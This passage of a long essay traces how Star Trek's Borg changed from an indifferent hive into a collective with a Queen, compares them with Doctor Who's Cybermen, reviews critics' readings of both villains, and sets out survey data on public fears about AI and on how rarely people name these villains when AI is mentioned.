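In "Q Who" a single drone appears in the Enterprise's engine room and starts examining the controls. Picard tells it that he means no harm and asks whether it understands him. "You're nothing to him," Q says, in dialogue quoted on Memory Alpha. Later the Borg cut out a section of the Enterprise's hull with eighteen people inside and take it aboard their own ship. The Borg have no quarrel with these people and take them only because they are in a part of the ship that the Borg want.

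The Borg's only message to the Enterprise warns the crew that they will be "punished" if they defend themselves, which is a strange threat from beings that don't care what anybody does.

Picard's first officer, Riker, takes a small party aboard the Borg ship and finds a nursery. He concludes that the Borg are born as living creatures and receive implants almost immediately, and he is astonished that they can link artificial intelligence directly to a brain. The Borg's first story therefore does include artificial intelligence, as a component inside a living person. Nothing in the episode suggests that the adult drones are captives. They seem to be a people who mechanise their own children, much as the people of Mondas mechanised themselves. A later series, *Star Trek: Voyager* (1995–2001), changed this by establishing that the Borg don't have children and get all their drones by assimilation.

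Michael Piller's "The Best of Both Worlds", broadcast in two parts in June and September 1990, changed what the Borg wanted, and the characters comment on the change. The Borg capture Picard and rename him Locutus because they expect humans to resist less if a familiar person speaks for the collective. According to Tor.com's *Star Trek* rewatch, when Riker offers to discuss terms, Locutus replies that discussion is irrelevant because there are no terms. A fleet of forty ships meets the Borg at a star called Wolf 359, and only one ship survives.

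*Resistance is futile* (2025), Reactor's essay on the episode, argues that the most terrifying thing about the Borg is that they turn their victims into monsters. That terror comes from Piller's version of the Borg, since Hurley's would have had no use for Picard. Picard's capture gave the audience a much stronger reason to care about the outcome, but it also meant that the Borg now saw something worth having in people, and so were already less indifferent than Hurley's.

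### How the collective works

Later writers filled in the details fairly consistently. Each drone has an implant that keeps it in constant contact with the others. A newly assimilated person hears their thoughts as a mass of voices that drowns out his own. He loses his name and gets a designation that gives his place in a group, such as Third of Five.

Drones share knowledge as well as orders. They work through possible solutions to a problem together and carry out the one they judge most efficient. Everything a captive knew becomes available to all of them, which is why the loss of Picard is a military disaster. But in "Scorpion" (1997), a *Voyager* story, the Borg are losing a war against Species 8472, whose bodies reject assimilation. Tor.com's *Star Trek* rewatch points out that the Borg learn by assimilating, so they know nothing about an enemy they can't assimilate. Voyager's crew learn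 more about Species 8472 by watching.

The Borg's adaptation to weapons is easiest to follow in "Q Who". Worf, the Enterprise's security chief, fires at the drone in the engine room with his weapon set to stun, and nothing happens. He raises the power and kills the drone. A second drone arrives at once, and a force field stops the next shot. The collective has lost almost nothing and has learned how to block the weapon. The second drone removes some useful components from the body and leaves. In later stories, crews keep changing the frequency of their weapons, which works for a few shots. The shields don't stop bullets, though, and in *First Contact* Picard kills two drones with a simulated machine gun.

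A Borg ship has no obvious target for an attacker. The drones run it jointly, so it has no bridge, no engine room and no captain to kill, bribe or persuade. When Worf's fire damages a fifth of the ship in "Q Who", the drones repair it.

The drones also ignore anyone who is neither a threat nor useful. In *First Contact*, Picard leads a party straight past working drones in a part of the Enterprise that the Borg have taken over. The earlier scene aboard the Borg ship in "Q Who" is similar, and the episode gives two possible explanations. Q says that people are nothing to the Borg, while Data suspects that the collective is concentrating on its repairs and hasn't noticed the visitors.

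Either way, this disregard is conditional. Drones that ignore intruders will attack as soon as the intruders interfere with their work. The Borg judge whole species in the same way. In *Voyager*, they consider a people called the Kazon unworthy of assimilation because absorbing them would make the collective less perfect. They take an interest in another people, the Brunali, only if they detect technology worth taking.

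### A drone called Hugh

These qualities made the Borg hard to use. Rick Berman, an executive producer, considered them impractical as regular villains, according to Memory Alpha. They appear in only six episodes over the seven years of *The Next Generation*, partly because they were expensive and partly because the writers struggled to think of ways to beat them.

René Echevarria's "I, Borg" (1992) solved the problem by taking one drone out of the collective. The Enterprise's crew find a young survivor, Third of Five, in a crashed ship. Data and the chief engineer, La Forge, plan to plant an unsolvable geometrical problem in his mind and send him home, where it would spread from drone to drone and disable them all. The ship's doctor objects that this is genocide. Meanwhile, La Forge names the drone Hugh and begins to befriend him.

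Picard, who has reason to hate the Borg, supports the plan until he talks to Hugh and hears him say "I" instead of "we". He offers Hugh asylum. Hugh would like to stay, but he knows the Borg will come looking for him, so he chooses to go back. Jonathan Del Arco, who played Hugh, said that when he first opened the script he heard the voice of his partner, who had developed dementia and died of AIDS.

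The story's moral argument depends on a drone having a person inside it whom the plan would wrong. Hurley's comparison of the Borg to insects left no room for such a person. Jeri Taylor, a producer who helped with the script, correctly expected that the Borg "would never be the same again".

In "Descent" (1993), Hugh's sense of self has spread to other drones, who do not know what to do with it. Data's brother Lore, a malicious android, takes charge of them and promises to make them wholly artificial. Lore is the first artificial intelligence to be the villain of a Borg story, but he comes from outside the collective, and the Borg are his victims.

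### The Queen

Brannon Braga and Ronald D. Moore wrote *Star Trek: First Contact* (1996), in which the Borg travel back in time to conquer Earth before it has starships. In their first version, the Borg were all drones. On the film's DVD commentary, they said the heroes needed somebody to talk to.

Braga told the story more fully in an oral history of the franchise, which SlashFilm's *Star Trek's Writers Didn't Invent The Borg Queen* quotes. Jonathan Dolgen, who ran Paramount and was a keen *Star Trek* fan, apparently told the writers that the Borg were boring. Braga remembered the complaint as "They're just zombies, you need a voice." The writers thought of a bee colony and decided to make a queen. By Braga's account Dolgen supplied only the objection, though SlashFilm's headline gives him the credit. Westmore had deliberately made the Borg look like zombies in 1989 because it was frightening.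 That worked for an hour of television in which Q and Guinan, the ship's bartender, did the talking for the Borg, but it was harder to fill a whole film that way.

Bees were an odd model for a ruler. A queen bee lays eggs, and the workers organise themselves without orders from her. A real hive is therefore closer to the leaderless Borg of "Q Who" than to the Borg of the film, whose Queen gives orders and lays no eggs.

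The Borg Queen calls herself "the one who is many". She captures Data and tries to win him over by giving him human skin and offering herself as a companion. He pretends to accept, then foils her plan. Nobody could have beaten Hurley's Borg this way, because they had no individual who could be deceived. The film also revises the 1990 story of Picard's capture, in which the Borg wanted him as a spokesman, by adding that the Queen was there and wanted him as a mate.

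The Borg Queen is consistent with the earlier Borg if she is a body through which the whole collective speaks. SlashFilm's *Star Trek* article on "Scorpion" prefers this interpretation but concedes that later episodes contradict it. In "Endgame" (2001), the last episode of *Voyager*, she gives orders to the collective's own voice. Dinh's *Everything You Need to Know About the Borg Queen*, on the franchise's official website, calls her the "central locus" that gives the hive order and direction.

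### Recovering from the collective

"Scorpion" is the last story with the leaderless Borg, and even here they have to talk. Voyager's captain, Kathryn Janeway, offers them a weapon against Species 8472 in return for safe passage through their territory. Guinan had warned Picard that the Borg don't negotiate, but these Borg agree because they are losing a war. Janeway refuses to communicate through an implant in her head, so they appoint a drone, Seven of Nine, to speak for them. They break the agreement as soon as the danger has passed. Janeway's crew cut Seven's link to the collective and keep her aboard.

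Seven was born Annika Hansen. The Borg took her as a child, along with her parents, scientists who were studying them. Her recovery runs through the remaining four seasons and is slow because she has lost something she valued. In "The Gift" (1997), Janeway refuses to let Seven return to the collective but acknowledges that she was part of billions of minds working together, with "no indecision, no doubts". This is the series' most sympathetic description of the collective. In "Human Error" (2001), Seven discovers that one of her implants will shut her down if she feels strong emotion, since the Borg treat emotion as a sign that a drone has become disconnected.

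After introducing Seven, the writers portrayed more drones as individuals. In "Unimatrix Zero" (2000), about one drone in a million can visit a shared dream world while resting and be itself there. These drones forget the dream world when they wake, until Voyager's crew help them remember it and they start a rebellion.

"Dark Frontier" (1999) brings the Queen back as Janeway's rival for the role of Seven's parent. TrekCore's *Behind the Scenes* recounts that the writers needed something spectacular for a period when networks compete for ratings. Braga wanted to outdo *First Contact*, and the director, Cliff Bole, "begged" the writers to bring the Queen in at the end of the first half. Susanna Thompson, who played her, thought of the Queen and Janeway as "two maternal figures" pulling at Seven. The Queen is trying to make one particular person love her, so she can hardly regard people as interchangeable.

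The Borg appeared in about twenty episodes of *Voyager*, often without being the main villains, and many fans complained that this was too many. According to Memory Alpha, which gives no source, Moore said that the Borg had lost their teeth because they had been defeated so many times.

### A kind Queen and a vengeful one

*Star Trek: Picard* (2020–23) took the changes further in two opposite directions. In its second season, a Borg Queen from another timeline merges with a lonely scientist, Agnes Jurati, who persuades the Queen to build a collective whose members choose to join. Four centuries later, these Borg ask to join the Federation, the alliance of planets that Starfleet serves, and offer to guard it against an unknown danger. The members are still linked but are no longer a threat, which suggests that people feared assimilation because it was forced.

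The third season brings back the original Queen, who survived the infection Voyager's crew gave her collective in "Endgame" by consuming her own drones. She now alters the DNA of Starfleet's crews instead of assimilating them as the Borg used to. She takes control of everyone under about twenty-five and sets out to destroy other life. In the terms used for the Daleks, she is hostile, whereas Hurley's Borg would have destroyed Starfleet if it got in their way but wouldn't have held a grudge against it.

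Each change had a practical reason. Dolgen wanted a voice, Bole wanted an exciting end to an episode, and the writers needed a weakness that the heroes could exploit. Drama depends on people wanting things from one another, and the Borg of 1989 wanted nothing that a character could offer or refuse. Together the changes turned a leaderless, indifferent mind into a ruler with feelings.

The next rogue artificial intelligence in *Star Trek* was a new one, Control, in the second season of *Star Trek: Discovery* (2019). Control is a computer system that takes over the body of an officer named Leland. Michelle Paradise, one of the programme's writers and producers, said that "we weren't thinking Borg at all", though fans guessed that they were watching the origin of the Borg. Alan van Sprang, who played Leland, guessed the same when he first read the script.

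### Did the Borg come from the Cybermen?

Much like the Borg, the Cybermen began without emotions and later acquired leaders who lost their tempers, and their writers kept showing that there was a person inside who could recover. The two villains are so alike that people often assume the Americans copied the British. Uncanny Magazine's *Almost Human*, an essay on disability, compares the Borg with the upgraded Cybermen of the revived *Doctor Who*, but this comparison isn't evidence of where Hurley got his idea.

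None of the Borg's makers quoted here said they had borrowed from the Cybermen. Hurley talked about insects and Wood about Giger. Memory Alpha's long account of how the Borg developed doesn't mention them as a source either. The makers could have known of the Cybermen, since American public television stations showed *Doctor Who* throughout the 1980s, and people don't always remember or acknowledge what influenced them.

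The timing makes it less likely that Hurley copied the Cybermen directly. His Borg came for machinery, and the most striking resemblance, the forced conversion of people, arrived a year later with Piller's script. The closest match in 1989 is Wood's idea of bodies that wear out and get mechanical replacements, which is very nearly what the Cyberman at the South Pole tells Polly. Wood explained that as people get older "one hip goes", and Pedler had also started from replacement surgery.

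The Borg and the Cybermen met in 2012 in the comic-book series *Assimilation²*. They form an alliance that soon collapses, and the Doctor and the crew of the Enterprise have to help the Borg defeat the Cybermen.

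## What critics have read in them

Critics have found far more meanings in the three villains than the makers said they intended. The villains have been read as communists, managers, immigrants, colonists and Margaret Thatcher's Britain, and occasionally as artificial intelligence. Most of these critics use close reading, arguing for what chosen scenes mean. A few use content analysis, sorting a larger set of episodes by recurring themes.

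### The Cybermen and Britain's worries

Geraghty studied the Cybermen's stories from 1966 to 2006, including some audio plays, because scholars of the cyborg had written almost entirely about American films. Geraghty connects the Cybermen of each period with British worries of the time. For 1966, Geraghty cites the writer Alan Barnes's suggestion that they stand for soulless communists, facing trigger-happy Americans at the South Pole.

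In *The Invasion* (1968) the threat is big business. Vaughn, the electronics magnate, boasts, "Uniformity, duplication. My whole empire is based on that principle." Geraghty takes this as a warning that Britons could lose their national identity and their individuality to faceless companies. The BBC showed the serial in the year the politician Enoch Powell was calling for Commonwealth immigrants to go home, so the Cybermen's invasion can also stand for immigration. In the 1980s the Cybermen stand for Thatcherites and then for fascists.

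Some of these links are stronger than others. Vaughn does talk about efficiency, and *Silver Nemesis* (1988) does have neo-Nazis in it, competing with the Cybermen for the same statue. But the American part of the 1968 reading depends on a parenthetical remark that big business can be read as American business, and the Thatcherite reading depends on little more than the date. In *Attack of the Cybermen* (1985), the Cybermen are trying to change history and save their home planet, which has no obvious connection to Thatcherism. There have been public worries in Britain every year since 1966, so a critic who matches episodes to worries by date will always find a match.

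The essay is more convincing about costumes. The first Cybermen had visible human skin, and Geraghty suggests that this made them more frightening than the fully metallic later ones, because it showed viewers how close they were to becoming Cybermen themselves. If people feared the Cybermen as machines, the later ones should have frightened them more.

Geraghty ends with a hopeful reading of the audio play *Spare Parts* (2002), set in the last days of Mondas. People hand more and more power to a "committee", which the essay describes as an artificial intelligence, and the committee calls them up for conversion. The Doctor thinks that without it they might have adapted to their implants, and the Cybermen might have been a power for good. Geraghty thinks this reflects a public that had come to accept technology and now worried about how people used it, but the essay's evidence about the public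 consists of popularity polls, which show that people liked the programme and its monsters.

### From the monster to the company

*From Cybermen to the TARDIS* (Nisbett and Paul, 2021) is a content analysis of the robots in *Doctor Who* since its 2005 revival. It examines dialogue, plots, characters and physical appearance, and it counts cyborgs as robots, so the Daleks and Cybermen are included. It identifies five themes: robots as a villain's henchmen, humans who have lost their humanity, robots as tools of capitalism, machines that malfunction, and robots as companions.

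They mainly argue that the programme's target has changed. They write that the early Daleks and Cybermen played on a fear of the strange and unknown, whereas in the newer episodes robots are commonplace and the criticism is aimed at whoever profits from them. Their clearest example is "Oxygen" (2017), set on a space station where a company sells its workers the air they breathe. The workers' spacesuits, which are simple robots, start killing them. The Doctor realises that the suits are working as the company designed them, killing the crew because they have become inefficient, and that the approaching ship carries their replacements. "We're fighting an algorithm, a spreadsheet, like every worker everywhere," he says.

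The Cybermen of 2006 fit this pattern well. Lumic's company makes them, and he tests the process on homeless men, whom he claims to have saved. But the analysis covers only episodes from 2005 onwards, so it can't show what the older series was like. A 1968 story had already linked the Cybermen to corporate greed through Vaughn's company. Nisbett and Paul also acknowledge that one of the newer episodes, "Kerblam!" (2018), contradicts the pattern. It is set in a giant warehouse where robots time the workers' breaks, but the computer system has a conscience and the killer is a discontented worker.

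The paper doesn't report the number of episodes or whether two people sorting them separately reached the same five themes. Nisbett and Paul also argue that watching *Doctor Who* helps people deal with their feelings about automation at work, but they didn't ask any viewers whether it does.

### Technology, bureaucracy and business

Lafond's (2020) master's thesis on the Borg and technophobia, the fear and mistrust of technology, comes closest to the common view of these villains. Lafond examines *First Contact* and ten television stories for portrayals of the Borg as alien to the self and as unnatural.

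Lafond's best examples concern death. In the *Voyager* episode "Mortal Coil" (1997), Seven of Nine uses Borg nanoprobes, which are microscopic machines, to revive Neelix, a crew member who has been dead for eighteen hours. He remembers nothing of the afterlife his religion promised and loses his faith. Seven also explains that a dead drone's memories remain in the collective, so the Borg are in a sense immortal. Lafond argues that this goes against the value most religions place on the individual soul. In the *Star Trek: Enterprise* episode "Regeneration" (2003), drones frozen in the Arctic for a century thaw and revive.

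Lafond chose the episodes because they express fear and mistrust of the Borg, and left out the long recoveries of Seven and of several rescued children. The thesis therefore shows in detail how some episodes express technophobia, but it can't show that Borg stories in general do. Even "Mortal Coil" is about a medical technology that saves a life. In the conclusion, Lafond also interprets the Borg as a hostile picture of socialism from the last years of the Cold War.

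Kavanagh, Kuhling and Keohane (2005), in *The Odyssey of Instrumental Rationality*, interpret the same villains as a bureaucracy. They use the German sociologist Max Weber's distinction between formal rationality, which means finding the most efficient way to reach a goal, and substantive rationality, which means judging whether the goal is worth reaching. Weber thought that science and bureaucracy make modern societies steadily better at the first without improving the second. For example, medicine can keep a badly damaged body alive long before people have agreed when to stop treatment. The Borg take this imbalance to its limit, because they calculate the best means to a fixed end and never discuss the end. This is a good description of what is chilling about them, but it would apply equally well to a bureaucracy that had no computers.

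Coulter (2016) reads the Borg as a metaphor for the business corporation, which replaces anyone who resists its purpose and goes on behaving as before. Coulter rejects the older comparison of corporations with machines, because a machine does nothing until somebody tells it to, while a corporation changes its own behaviour to survive. Coulter thinks an ant colony is a better comparison. Hurley also started from insects, although he didn't mention corporations.

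A commentary from the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market organisation, compares the Borg with Marxism and Nazism, which enslaved their own citizens and plundered their neighbours. It extends the comparison to people who want to tax and redistribute what others produce. So the Borg can stand for capitalism or for its opponents, depending on the critic's politics. Both readings rely on the fact that the Borg take what others have made and that their members can't refuse.

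### Can television show a collective?

International relations scholars Patrick Thaddeus Jackson and Daniel Nexon approach the Borg through American anti-collectivism, the distrust of anything that puts the group before the person. In "Representation Is Futile?", their chapter in Weldes's collection *To Seek Out New Worlds* (2003), they ask whether a collective can be represented at all. To represent can mean to depict or to speak for, and the Borg's writers had trouble with both, because a camera has to show individuals and a collective needs a speaker to talk to the heroes.

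Star Trek's writers solved their problems with the Borg by turning to individuals each time: Locutus, Hugh, the Queen and then Seven. A reviewer for Salon (1996) complained that the Queen took away the Borg's most interesting trait, their distributed intelligence. Den of Geek notes that Starfleet's captains, famous for their speeches about tolerance, hardly seem to want to understand the Borg. Picard gives up his plan to destroy them only after a drone has said "I".

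The problem Jackson and Nexon raise seems real beyond a single episode like "Q Who". It also limits what anyone can learn from the later Borg, who may be better evidence of how American television portrays a group mind than of what such a mind would be like.

Wertheim (2002), in a chapter on *First Contact*, argues that Western viewers misunderstand the collective even when they see it on screen, because they assume that people must be either separate individuals or identical parts of a mass. But the Borg add the differences of every species they absorb, so the collective should become more varied as it grows. Wertheim compares it to the hybrid creatures in Hieronymus Bosch's paintings, part animal and part instrument, which nobody can classify. Wood's costumes support this reading a little, since she gave each drone different machinery, but the scripts mostly don't, because the drones all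 speak with one voice and do the same few things. Wertheim blames this on the designers' and writers' lack of imagination.

The fear of communism is still the most common political explanation of the Borg. Gibson (2022), in *The Totalitarianism of the Borg*, broadens it to totalitarianism in general, contrasting Picard's belief in the individual will with Seven's complaint that individuals are erratic and disorganised. *The Star-Trek Borg as an all-American captivity narrative* (2012) argues against the communist reading because the Borg stayed popular after the Cold War ended. It traces them to the captivity narrative, a 400-year-old American genre in which Native Americans capture a settler. This explains the importance of Picard's capture and Seven's difficult return, which a simple allegory of communism doesn't. The argument from popularity is weaker, because a fear of collectivism can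 outlast the Soviet Union, as the FEE commentary on taxes shows.

### Foreigners, disabled people and women

The captivity reading puts the Borg in the place of Native Americans, which raises an objection to all three villains. A story that teaches viewers to fear a faceless mass may direct that fear at real groups. Wertheim calls the Borg an "insect-virus-commie-machine" and says they embody a Western fantasy that communists, people from nearly all Asian cultures and, in 2002, especially Muslims have no individuality and all look alike.

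The Borg inherited the zombie's grey skin and lack of will. In a Reactor essay on "The Best of Both Worlds", the historian of science Surekha Davies links the zombie to white plantation owners in the Caribbean, who misread West African religious practices as sorcery that could raise the half-dead. The owners were badly outnumbered by the people they had enslaved, and feared a revolt.

Several critics reply that the Borg represent us. Lynette Russell and Nathan Wolski, whose 2001 article Geraghty summarises, call the Borg a mirror of colonialism. The Federation spreads its values through trade and treaties while promising not to interfere, and the Borg do the same thing openly and by force. Kavanagh and colleagues point out that Q shows Picard the Borg as a preview of his future, and suggest that the Enterprise will become like the Borg cube if the Federation carries on as it is. Wertheim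 adds that humans have always been hybrids, because we have depended on tools since the first sticks and bones. These replies show that the stories can be used to criticise the people who feel safest watching them, but the objection remains, since a viewer can easily enjoy the battle and never think of the Federation as an empire.

Another problem is that Davros and Lumic, who both build monsters, are both disabled and use wheelchairs. Lumic builds his because he wants to escape his failing body. Tom MacRae, who wrote Lumic, said in an interview quoted by Geraghty that the character was not an evil genius but "a man who is very ill and desperate to save himself". MacRae meant this sympathetically, but it makes Lumic's illness the reason the Cybermen exist.

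In November 2023 Russell T Davies brought Davros back, uninjured and on his feet, in a short scene for the charity appeal Children in Need. Davies said that he and others on the production team disliked the association of disability with evil, and that they now saw Davros as he appeared in the scene. The change doesn't affect the Daleks, whose casings began as vehicles for damaged bodies that couldn't move around without them.

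The prostheses of the Borg and the Cybermen are a sign of what they have lost. Uncanny Magazine cites the moment when Picard, just cut off from the collective and still covered in implants, says he feels "almost human". The line is funny only if the audience agrees that someone with that much machinery attached is not quite a person.

Tyrrell (2021) examines the removal of Seven's implants. When Seven learns that the removal saved her life, she calls it unacceptable and says that the crew should have let her die. Janeway says that she can imagine what it is like to be Borg. Tyrrell compares this claim to exercises in which able-bodied people simulate a disability. The disability scholar Alison Kafer criticises such exercises for dwelling on hardship and for suggesting that people can know a disability by trying it out. On this reading, Janeway imposes a cure on someone who didn't ask for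 one. But Seven didn't ask for the implants either, since the Borg took her as a child.

*Star Trek* also has a hero with a prosthesis, the blind engineer La Forge, who sees with the help of technology. Wertheim asks what his implants make him, if flesh joined to machinery is supposed to be the enemy. One answer is that La Forge controls his equipment, while a Borg drone's equipment controls the drone. In that case the stories are about power over a person rather than prostheses, but the distinction is much less clear in their images.

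Critics of the Borg Queen object to how the film treats a powerful woman. Wertheim argues that she has to die because she has desires of her own and makes men their objects, which the film presents as unnatural. Geraghty places her in a line of seductive female machines that begins with the metal woman in *Metropolis* and continues in "Cyberwoman" (2006), an episode of the *Doctor Who* spin-off *Torchwood* with the first female Cyberman on screen. In 1985 the theorist Donna Haraway had hoped that the cyborg might free women from fixed ideas about the sexes, but these stories do nearly the opposite by making technology look like a dangerous woman. Wertheim does find something subversive in the Queen's scenes with Data, who doesn't mind being the passive partner and learns from her what it is like to have skin.

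### Where artificial intelligence comes in

Wertheim sees Data as the real victim of *First Contact*. Data is conscious and has wishes, but his programming makes him give up those wishes whenever they conflict with human needs, and Picard tells him to switch off his emotions when they become inconvenient. Wertheim calls this slavery and considers it worse than the life of a drone, who at least shares in the collective's experience. Data, unlike the drones, is an artificial intelligence, so the chapter discusses how humans and AI might treat each other, but Wertheim's fear is that the machine will be mistreated.

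AI is only a detail in most of the other readings. Geraghty finds it in the committee in *Spare Parts*, which has no equivalent in the television stories. Lafond cites the journalist Brian J. Robb, who found that at least twelve of the original *Star Trek*'s 79 episodes dealt with the dangers of advanced technology and AI, but all of these predate the Borg. *The Borg as Contagious Collectivist Techno‐Totalitarian Transhumanists* (2016) lists six anxieties that people attach to the Borg: militarism, genocide, cruelty, totalitarian collectivism, torturous technology and physical monstrousness. The list doesn't mention intelligent machines.

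Of the five themes that Nisbett and Paul found, malfunctioning machines is the closest to present-day worries about AI. In "Smile" (2017), tiny robots that have built a colony for human settlers treat grief as a threat to happiness and kill anyone who is sad. None of the examples under this theme is a Dalek or Cybermen story. Although Nisbett and Paul were looking for robots, they placed those villains mainly under another theme, people who have lost their humanity.

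Surekha Davies, writing in September 2025, gives AI more attention than the other critics do. She compares the Borg's seizure of people's knowledge and talents with the way companies build language models from human writing and art, and notes that both claim to serve a greater good. She also fears that people who live on machine-made imitations may become drones themselves, their minds controlled by "whoever programs the system". The danger she describes comes from companies and from our own passivity, not from machines with a will of their own. In the same essay, she also finds colonialism and digital surveillance in the Borg.

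The dates of these readings are a problem for the claim that the villains shaped the public's idea of AI. Wertheim saw prejudice against Muslims in the Borg in 2002, Coulter saw the corporations behind climate change in 2016, and Surekha Davies saw language models once they were in the news. Each critic brought a current worry to episodes that had been around for years, which is at least as consistent with the news shaping how people see the Borg as with the reverse.

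It is hard to call any of these readings wrong. Kavanagh and colleagues say openly that they use *Star Trek* mainly for teaching, to make theories vivid. Such a reading succeeds if it helps a student understand Weber, whatever viewers in 1989 may have thought.

Two readers commented on the Reactor essay. One wrote that the Borg's ability to represent the fear of AI was "accidental, not designed", and that the first *Terminator* film did it better. The other liked the comparison with language models but hadn't thought much about it before, partly because the Borg aren't totally artificial, which "many forget".

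## What surveys show about science fiction and fear of AI

Few people name a fictional machine when researchers ask what AI brings to mind. Those who do mostly name a film, often *The Terminator*. *Star Trek* gets a handful of mentions, but the Borg, the Daleks and the Cybermen don't appear in any of the published counts discussed here. People who watch a lot of science fiction don't reliably fear AI more than other people.

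### How worried people are

About eight in ten American adults want their government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published in October. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report from the same poll that 64% think AI is developing too fast, 27% think the pace is about right and 8% think it is too slow. They write that the risk of AI escaping human control and hurting humanity, "once the stuff of science fiction", is becoming a more pressing concern.

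The people Ortutay and Sanders interviewed talked about current events. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, was most worried about losing his job, and pictured driverless trucks on the motorway day and night. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, was annoyed that nobody was regulating AI companies. A King's College London survey found similar worries in Britain. In ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, Bobby Duffy of King's describes real concern about jobs, especially entry-level ones. The survey also found that two-thirds of the public want AI companies closely regulated, even if that slows development.

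In 2016, 36% of the British public already thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, according to a British Science Association survey reported in Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 47.9% of 1,099 American adults agreed in mid-2023 that AI was likely to cause human extinction. The two surveys asked different questions in different countries, so they don't establish a trend.

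Anthis and colleagues asked two separate samples some of the same questions, in late 2021 and in spring 2023. The share who thought AI might harm them personally rose from 50.7% to 58.7%, and the share who thought it might harm future generations rose from 69.2% to 74.7%. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, when the Daleks had already been on television for almost sixty years. News about real systems is therefore a more likely cause of the rise than the Daleks, though two surveys can't establish the cause.

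### Which machines people name

The most detailed count is in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022). In March 2020, the researchers asked 1,936 American adults what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Robots were by far the most common answer, given by 554 people. Only 203, about one in ten, mentioned science fiction.

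Of these, 35 named *The Terminator* or its computer, Skynet. Fifteen named *I, Robot*, twelve the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, and ten HAL, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Five named *Star Trek*, and at least one of those meant Data, the friendly android. More people named Amazon's voice assistant Alexa (45) than the Terminator. The list covers only the most common answers, so a few people could have named the Daleks, but not many.

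Americans are less likely than the British to have grown up with *Doctor Who*, so Britain is a better place to look for its influence. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports a survey of 1,078 people in the UK, which a market research firm ran for the BBC, the maker of *Doctor Who*. Of the 622 people who answered when asked how they would describe AI to a friend, a quarter mentioned robots and only 14 mentioned fiction. Six named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, two *The Terminator*, two *Star Trek*, one *I, Robot* and one *Star Wars*, but nobody named *Doctor Who*.

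Cave and colleagues warn that 14 answers are too few to support conclusions about the influence of fiction, but they do show that few British people readily thought of Daleks or Cybermen when the subject was AI.

Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, surveyed 10,005 people in Australia, Canada, the United States, South Korea, France, Brazil, India and Nigeria in July 2019. They asked what feelings or emotions came to mind at the phrase "artificial intelligence" and sorted the answers into 92 categories. One category was for Skynet or the Terminator, and another covered every other film, programme, book or character. Any mentions of the Borg, the Daleks or the Cybermen would have been grouped with mentions of characters such as HAL, so the categories do not show whether anyone named them.

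Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020. When asked for one word to describe AI, 36.7% referred to robots or androids. Another 11% referred to future technology, often by naming a fictional machine such as R2-D2 from *Star Wars* or HAL.

They also asked people whether each of 15 films, series and games portrayed AI positively or negatively. *Doctor Who* wasn't on the list, but *Star Trek* was. 30.6% called its portrayal positive, 6.9% called it negative, and about half said it was mixed. For *The Terminator*, 16.1% said positive and 34.7% negative. If people thought mainly of the Borg when they rated *Star Trek*, its score should have been much worse. Data and the ship's helpful computer probably explain the more positive rating.

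All these counts are limited because nobody asked what the robots looked like, although robots were the most common answer in both American surveys and appeared in a quarter of the British descriptions. In a University of Delaware thesis on how people understand AI, Obozintsev found that participants' open-ended answers echoed the threatening computers and killer robots of film and television. Someone who hasn't followed the plots could easily think of a Dalek as a killer robot, and a person who wrote "scary robots" in the British survey might have been picturing a Cyberman.

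### Familiar and unfamiliar stories about AI

Cave and colleagues also tested whether people recognised the stories when given no titles or characters. They described four common hopes about AI and four fears that go with them. People said whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, then rated it on two ten-point scales, from concerned to excited and from unlikely to likely. In the table, "concerned" means a score of 1 to 3, and "excited" and "likely" mean 8 to 10.

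| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier by doing more tasks | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Please us so well that we prefer it to people | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
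| Transform medicine so that we live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Enhance our bodies until we are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

The last row is almost the story of Mondas, whose people replaced their bodies piece by piece. It was the least familiar of the eight, even though the survey was done in Britain, where the Cybermen had first appeared on television in 1966.

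It seems more likely that most people didn't count the Cybermen as a story about AI than that they had forgotten them. The question was about AI enhancing our bodies, whereas surgeons made the Cybermen, so a fan who answered no would have been right. People disliked the idea when they heard it, with 38% concerned and only 8% excited, but they didn't expect it to happen.

The fear respondents knew best was that machines would replace people. This is the older fear of mechanisation, which worried mill workers long before AI. The survey's wording mixed work with friendship, which Cave and colleagues admit was an oversight, so the 51% who were concerned weren't all thinking about their jobs.

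Recognition also varied by class. Only 38.7% of people with lower incomes and less education had heard that computers might become more powerful than us, compared with 47.1% of the better off. Cave and colleagues found this surprising, because tabloid newspapers often illustrate even harmless AI stories with a picture of the Terminator.

### Whether people blame fiction

None of the studies of viewing described here asked worried people directly whether a story or a real event had worried them. Cave and colleagues recommend further research on this. The nearest evidence comes from Kelley and colleagues, who asked people where they had learned about AI in the past year. Social media was the most common answer (45%), followed by television reports (42%) and films or television shows (40%). People could choose several sources, and those who learned about AI from a film did not necessarily come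 to fear it as a result.

Some respondents gave reasons in their written answers, citing either science fiction or real technology. An American asked whether nobody watched films or read science fiction, and added, "It ALWAYS ends badly". An Australian wondered whether AI might be "the beginning of the end (a la Terminator)". A Brazilian blamed two fatal Boeing 737 Max accidents on aircraft that made their own decisions. A Nigerian complained about an app that undresses people in photographs, and an American suspected that a phone was listening in on conversations. Kelley and colleagues chose these answers as illustrations and didn't count how many people gave each kind of reason.

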